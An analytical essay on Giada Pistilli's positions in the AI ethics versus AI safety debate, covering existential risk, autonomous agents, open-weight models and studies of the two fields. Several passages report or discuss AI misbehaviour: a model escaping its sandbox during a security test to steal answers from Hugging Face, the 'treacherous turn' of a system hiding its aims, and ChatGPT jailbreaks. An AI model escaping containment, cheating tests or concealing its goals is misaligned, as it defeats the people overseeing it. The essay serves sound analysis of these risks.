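The evidence from legislation is more mixed. The European Union's AI Act covers loss of control and threats to fundamental rights in the same rules for powerful models, so attention to one did not exclude the other. But the EU is already enforcing those rules, while it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. This is the order Pistilli would fear, but the dates alone don't show that worry about extinction caused the delay.

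Nobody seems to have measured how talk of superintelligence affects funding for work on present harms. Comparing each field's total funding would not be enough, because it would not show what donors would otherwise have funded. Someone who gives money to prevent human extinction might otherwise have given it to pandemic research, in which case AI ethics loses nothing. But a university with one post to fill in the ethics of technology has to choose between the two fields.

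### Which harms come first

In the op-ed, Pistilli mostly asserts, rather than argues, that present harms should take priority. She writes that AI systems are increasingly pervasive and raise "countless ethical and social justice questions", but does not name one. Her AGI paper is more specific and raises concerns about data workers and a monoculture of values.

The case for putting present harms first is fairly strong. Unlike the predicted harms of superintelligence, present harms already have victims, their causes are known, and regulators can see whether a fix worked.

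But certainty is only part of what makes a harm important. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Nobody can check this number, and it may be far too high, but even a much smaller chance would matter a great deal because so many people would die. To show that present harms should come first, Pistilli would need to argue either that the probability is negligible or that nobody can do anything useful about the risk yet, and the op-ed argues neither.

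Pistilli writes that the interests of the humans involved matter, not those of the machines. That is reasonable if machines have no interests. But if a machine were conscious and could suffer, its suffering would also be a present harm, and researchers have already begun looking for signs of pleasure and pain in language models. The order of priorities therefore depends on Pistilli being right that the appearance of a mind is an illusion.

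### From consciousness to extinction

The op-ed's title refers to consciousness, but the op-ed offers reassurance about superintelligence. A superintelligent machine need not be conscious, so doubts about machine consciousness don't justify doubts about superintelligence. A machine that breaks into a company's network harms the company whether or not the machine feels anything. GPT-6.2 Astra got into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every run, and this could be measured without settling whether the model was conscious. Hussain and colleagues write that it is mostly a system's behavior "that impacts the world".

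Lemoine's mistake is therefore not evidence that the extinction statement was mistaken. The signatories could agree with everything Pistilli wrote about LaMDA. The complaint about attention does carry over, since someone can object to frightening the public with speculative stories whether they are about a lonely machine or a deadly one. That objection is weaker against warnings of extinction, because the harm would be much greater if they turned out to be true.

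Pistilli does not seem to have commented on extinction, or on either of the 2023 statements, in the French, Italian or English press, and her interviews that year were about other subjects. Orange, the French telecoms company, summarized her concerns about generative AI as poor data, copyright disputes and bias from undisclosed training data. The Good Robot's *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli* covered corporate ethics, competing values and French feminism.

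Margaret Mitchell, Pistilli's colleague at Hugging Face, and three other researchers answered the pause letter with a joint statement on 31 March 2023, according to a copy on the Nexa mailing list. They stressed that the harms of "so-called AI" are real. Pistilli was not a co-author. Her skepticism about existential risk is therefore inferred from what she wrote about superintelligence in 2022, and it would be a mistake to credit her with a view on how likely extinction is.

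## Where Pistilli stands toward AI safety researchers

### The 2022 Twitter thread

The viral Twitter thread that preceded Pistilli's op-ed dates from around the beginning of June 2022. She attributed its success to the number of colleagues who kept getting the same questions about conscious AI. Some were as impatient as she was. Vice's *Google’s AI Isn’t Sentient But It Is Biased and Terrible* quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, who was "clinically annoyed" by the debate over LaMDA and asked why people were having it.

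The op-ed contains little else about the thread. A fuller, second-hand account comes from a commenter on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and often gives existential risk a high priority. According to this commenter, Pistilli knew about the possible threat from superintelligence but had chosen to work on other problems in AI ethics. People kept telling her that this was negligent and irresponsible, she felt alienated from her own field, and she now refused to discuss sentience or AGI. The commenter considered this a loss and thought people worried about existential risk had helped cause it by treating colleagues with other priorities badly.

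If the paraphrase is accurate, Pistilli was objecting at least partly to the lectures, which is different from believing the danger is imaginary. But the op-ed doesn't mention the accusations or a refusal to discuss the subject again, and she returned to writing about conscious AI within weeks.

The commenter was responding to a collection of 20 screenshots of tweets attacking AI safety, which also appeared on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The person who collected them found many of the tweets poorly reasoned but worried about their influence on other AI researchers. Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One reader doubted that a typical machine learning researcher would ever see most of the tweets, except those by Pistilli and one other critic. Another thought the criticism was mild by Twitter's standards.

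Some people in AI safety accept that their movement deals poorly with outsiders. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, six respondents thought the movement could communicate better with the wider world, and Holly Elmore suspected it was deliberately insular, to avoid people who saw things differently. The field is also less united than its critics may assume. Many of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected.

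### A paper against fully autonomous agents

In February 2025 Pistilli co-authored *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Its main concern, loss of human control, is also central to AI safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues define an AI agent as software that can plan to suit its circumstances in an unpredictable environment. They describe five levels, based on how much of a program's behavior the AI model controls.

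| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
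| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The step from the fourth level to the fifth is the largest. Suppose a developer builds a travel assistant that can search for flights and read a calendar, but gives it no way to make payments. At the first four levels it can't buy a ticket, however badly it misunderstands its user, but at the fifth it might write its own code to make payments.

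Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, then worked out how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and equity. They argue that errors compound. A person can ignore a chatbot's factual error, but an agent may act on the mistake and then take several more steps that depend on it. People are also more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right. The argument is plausible, but nobody measured how much harm agents do at each level of autonomy, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is an informed judgment rather than an experimental result.

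They also claim to find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They expect agents to become more helpful as autonomy increases and suggest that more autonomous systems might find new solutions to environmental problems. Their case would be stronger if they argued that people can get most of these benefits without making agents fully autonomous.

It is also unclear exactly what they want to rule out. Their list of levels defines a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and runs new code, but elsewhere they add that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". The difference matters because AI coding agents now routinely write and run new code, usually inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep mistakes from spreading. Under the looser definition, developers have already built what the paper opposes, while under the stricter one,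 whether they have depends largely on whether the sandbox holds. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers, so the risk of an AI system getting past the limits people set for it is no longer purely speculative.

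On AGI, the joint paper is milder than Pistilli's own writing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge an argument that AGI would be fully autonomous, in which case their position would rule it out. They respond that if anyone develops AGI, humans should always keep some control over it. In her thesis a year earlier, Pistilli wanted developers to prioritize narrow AI over AGI. She may still want that, since the paper's milder position also had to satisfy three co-authors.

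Much of the paper would be familiar to AI safety researchers. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways for people to override agents, and methods for verifying that an agent cannot escape its constraints. They also worry that actions that look safe individually could combine to do harm. They compare this to Bostrom's paper-clip example and to instrumental convergence, the technical term for Bengio's worry about subgoals such as survival. The comparison is loose, because instrumental convergence concerns what a system would do to pursue its goal, while many of their examples are accidents.

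The paper ends with a near miss from 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the mistake. Nobody died, but the possible harm was so great that waiting for a worse example would be foolish. People who warn of existential risk from AI reason in much the same way. Pistilli had complained in 2022 about narratives of fear, but in this paper she is willing to warn about disasters that have not happened.

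The biggest difference is over how people might lose control. Mitchell and colleagues write of people *ceding* it, which developers and users can avoid by choosing less autonomous systems. Many AI safety researchers fear that a capable system could also take control that nobody meant to give it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system hides its real aims until it is strong enough to overpower people. A human veto is much less useful against such a system, because the person holding it may see no reason to use it.

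### Who should write the safeguards

Keeping humans in control doesn't settle which humans should have that control. In *Preserving Agency*, a September 2025 post for Hugging Face, Pistilli criticizes safeguards that experts design and users have to accept. Announcing the post there, she called the balance between protecting people and respecting their agency one of the hardest challenges in AI safety. She evidently doesn't reserve the term "AI safety" for people who worry about extinction.

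Her example is an AI companion that responds to any mention of feelings by telling the user to seek professional help. Its designers want to prevent unhealthy dependence, but someone who has had a stressful day may find this response dismissive. Pistilli would prefer the companion to explain that it processes patterns in language and does not truly understand emotions, and then continue the conversation. She wants teachers and students to help set the limits for AI in schools, and patients and caregivers to do the same in healthcare.

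Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) applies this argument to the power of AI companies. It builds on Pistilli's post but refers to her in the third person, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of hers. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content against a policy the user writes. Hugging Face welcomed the release but pointed out that OpenAI had not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems, so outsiders could inspect the model without learning what rules OpenAI applied to its own products.

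The worry is that when a few companies write the rules, their blind spots affect everyone. If a company's filter wrongly flags an ordinary expression in some dialect as a threat, it will do so in every product that uses it, and the people affected may never find out why. This resembles the monoculture of values that Pistilli feared in 2022.

The posts are less convincing on what should replace corporate control. Hugging Face calls for shared safety benchmarks, public registries of safeguards and tests that include ordinary users. These would make it easier to compare rules, but communities also disagree among themselves, and the people with time to help design a chatbot may not be typical users.

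Pistilli accepts some top-down measures. She grants that a protocol too intrusive for casual conversation can be essential for someone in crisis. She also supports a proposal by Avijit Ghosh and co-authors for regulators to evaluate and certify safety tools that communities have developed. The joint paper on agents is much stricter, since a rule against building fully autonomous agents makes no exception for users who want one. In 2022, she had already called for setting limits on general-purpose models in advance.

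These positions are consistent if what matters is who bears the risk. An adult who confides in a chatbot every evening mostly risks their own well-being, which is a good reason to let them choose. An agent that writes its own code can harm people who never agreed to use it. Pistilli does not make this distinction explicitly, but it would explain why she is much more permissive about companions than about agents.

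### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

An obvious objection to relying on open development for safety is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer may never know, and has no way to recall the copies.

In *Preserving Agency*, Pistilli answers a different objection, that publishing safeguards helps attackers find ways around them. She draws on cybersecurity, where systems that depend on secrecy tend to be fragile and the best ones stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. This is a good reply when the defender still controls the safeguard, because attackers who know how it works still have to get past it. But attackers can download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards from their own copy.

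OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard is a case where openness works well. A company can run the model as a filter on its own chatbot, and the chatbot's users cannot switch it off even though anyone can study it. But the filter cannot stop someone from running a different model without safeguards on their own computer.

Pistilli also argues that malicious people already have access to sophisticated AI and can develop their own harmful tools. This is a strong argument when a new model is no more capable than those already available, because publishing it adds little danger. But publishing the first model that could reliably help someone make a biological weapon would add a great deal, so the argument could fail for a future release even if it has held for every one so far.

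Keeping models closed also has drawbacks. Willison argues that unequal access to AI models is making software harder to secure, and secrecy leaves the important decisions with the few companies that worry Pistilli. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found that, when it comes to open-weight models, AI ethics researchers are more concerned with accountability, while AI safety researchers mainly study misuse. Both concerns are justified, because publishing a model weakens the company's control over it and also makes it harder for anyone else to restrain.

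Hugging Face and Mistral both publish open-weight models, so Pistilli's employers have had a business interest in this dispute. Staff from both companies also contributed to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, and Hugging Face was one of the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

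### Whether the two communities are compatible

Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mostly on the AI safety side, regards the two communities as natural allies. Both want developers to be more careful, and both face opposition from AI accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the greater threat. They also share a technical problem. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that until they learned, neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor the people afraid of being killed by it would get what they wanted.

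They might still compete for attention, as the distraction argument assumes. Häggström points out that this depends on whether total attention is fixed. If warnings about extinction make people take all the risks of AI more seriously, AI ethics can gain even while its share shrinks. For example, if total funding grows from $100 million to $150 million and AI ethics' share falls from 60% to 50%, its funding still rises from $60 million to $75 million.

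Häggström cites two early studies that point this way. Grunewald found that AI ethics received substantially more attention and resources in 2023 after the two open letters, though other events that year could explain the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems. The later experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign of distraction.

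Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected both communities to accuse each other of stealing attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison supports this. They used a language model to classify papers, checked a sample themselves, and found that 1.48% of AI ethics papers openly confronted the other field, compared with 0.34% of AI safety papers. However, if the account of Pistilli's Twitter thread is right, she came under pressure from the AI safety side. Remarks like the ones she reportedly heard rarely appear in academic papers, so studies of the literature would miss them.

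Open conflict was rare in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and 75% of AI ethics papers and 60% of AI safety papers never mentioned the other field. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their method can't detect intentions. A paper on an unrelated technical problem would count as disengaged even though those tensions weren't relevant to it. Still, they are probably right that silence lets each side keep a caricature of the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and finds that more than 80% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics.

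The subjects are closer than this separation suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that most dealt with practical problems in existing systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest included the papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as a project to prevent extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the risk resist safety measures. They still consider existential risk an important research subject.

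The review found a broad field partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". A method for helping an image classifier handle blurred photographs could count if its inventors gave safety as a motive. They left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023. They make a good case that Pistilli's concerns fit within AI safety broadly understood, but their sample is weaker evidence about the people who reportedly called her negligent.

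Pistilli has a real disagreement with those people. Häggström thinks the crucial question is whether the existential risk is real. In his view, moving resources to present harms makes sense if it is not, but telling people to stop talking about it is a serious mistake if it is. He complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. This is a fair criticism of Pistilli's op-ed, but people can cooperate without settling whether the risk is real. A reliable way to override an AI agent would be useful whether the agent was about to empty someone's bank account or do something far worse.

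AI safety and AI ethics already overlap on how to align AI systems with human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31% of the papers that seriously combined the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. AI safety researchers contribute methods for training a model to follow a set of values, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values those should be, as Pistilli did about GPT-3 in 2022.
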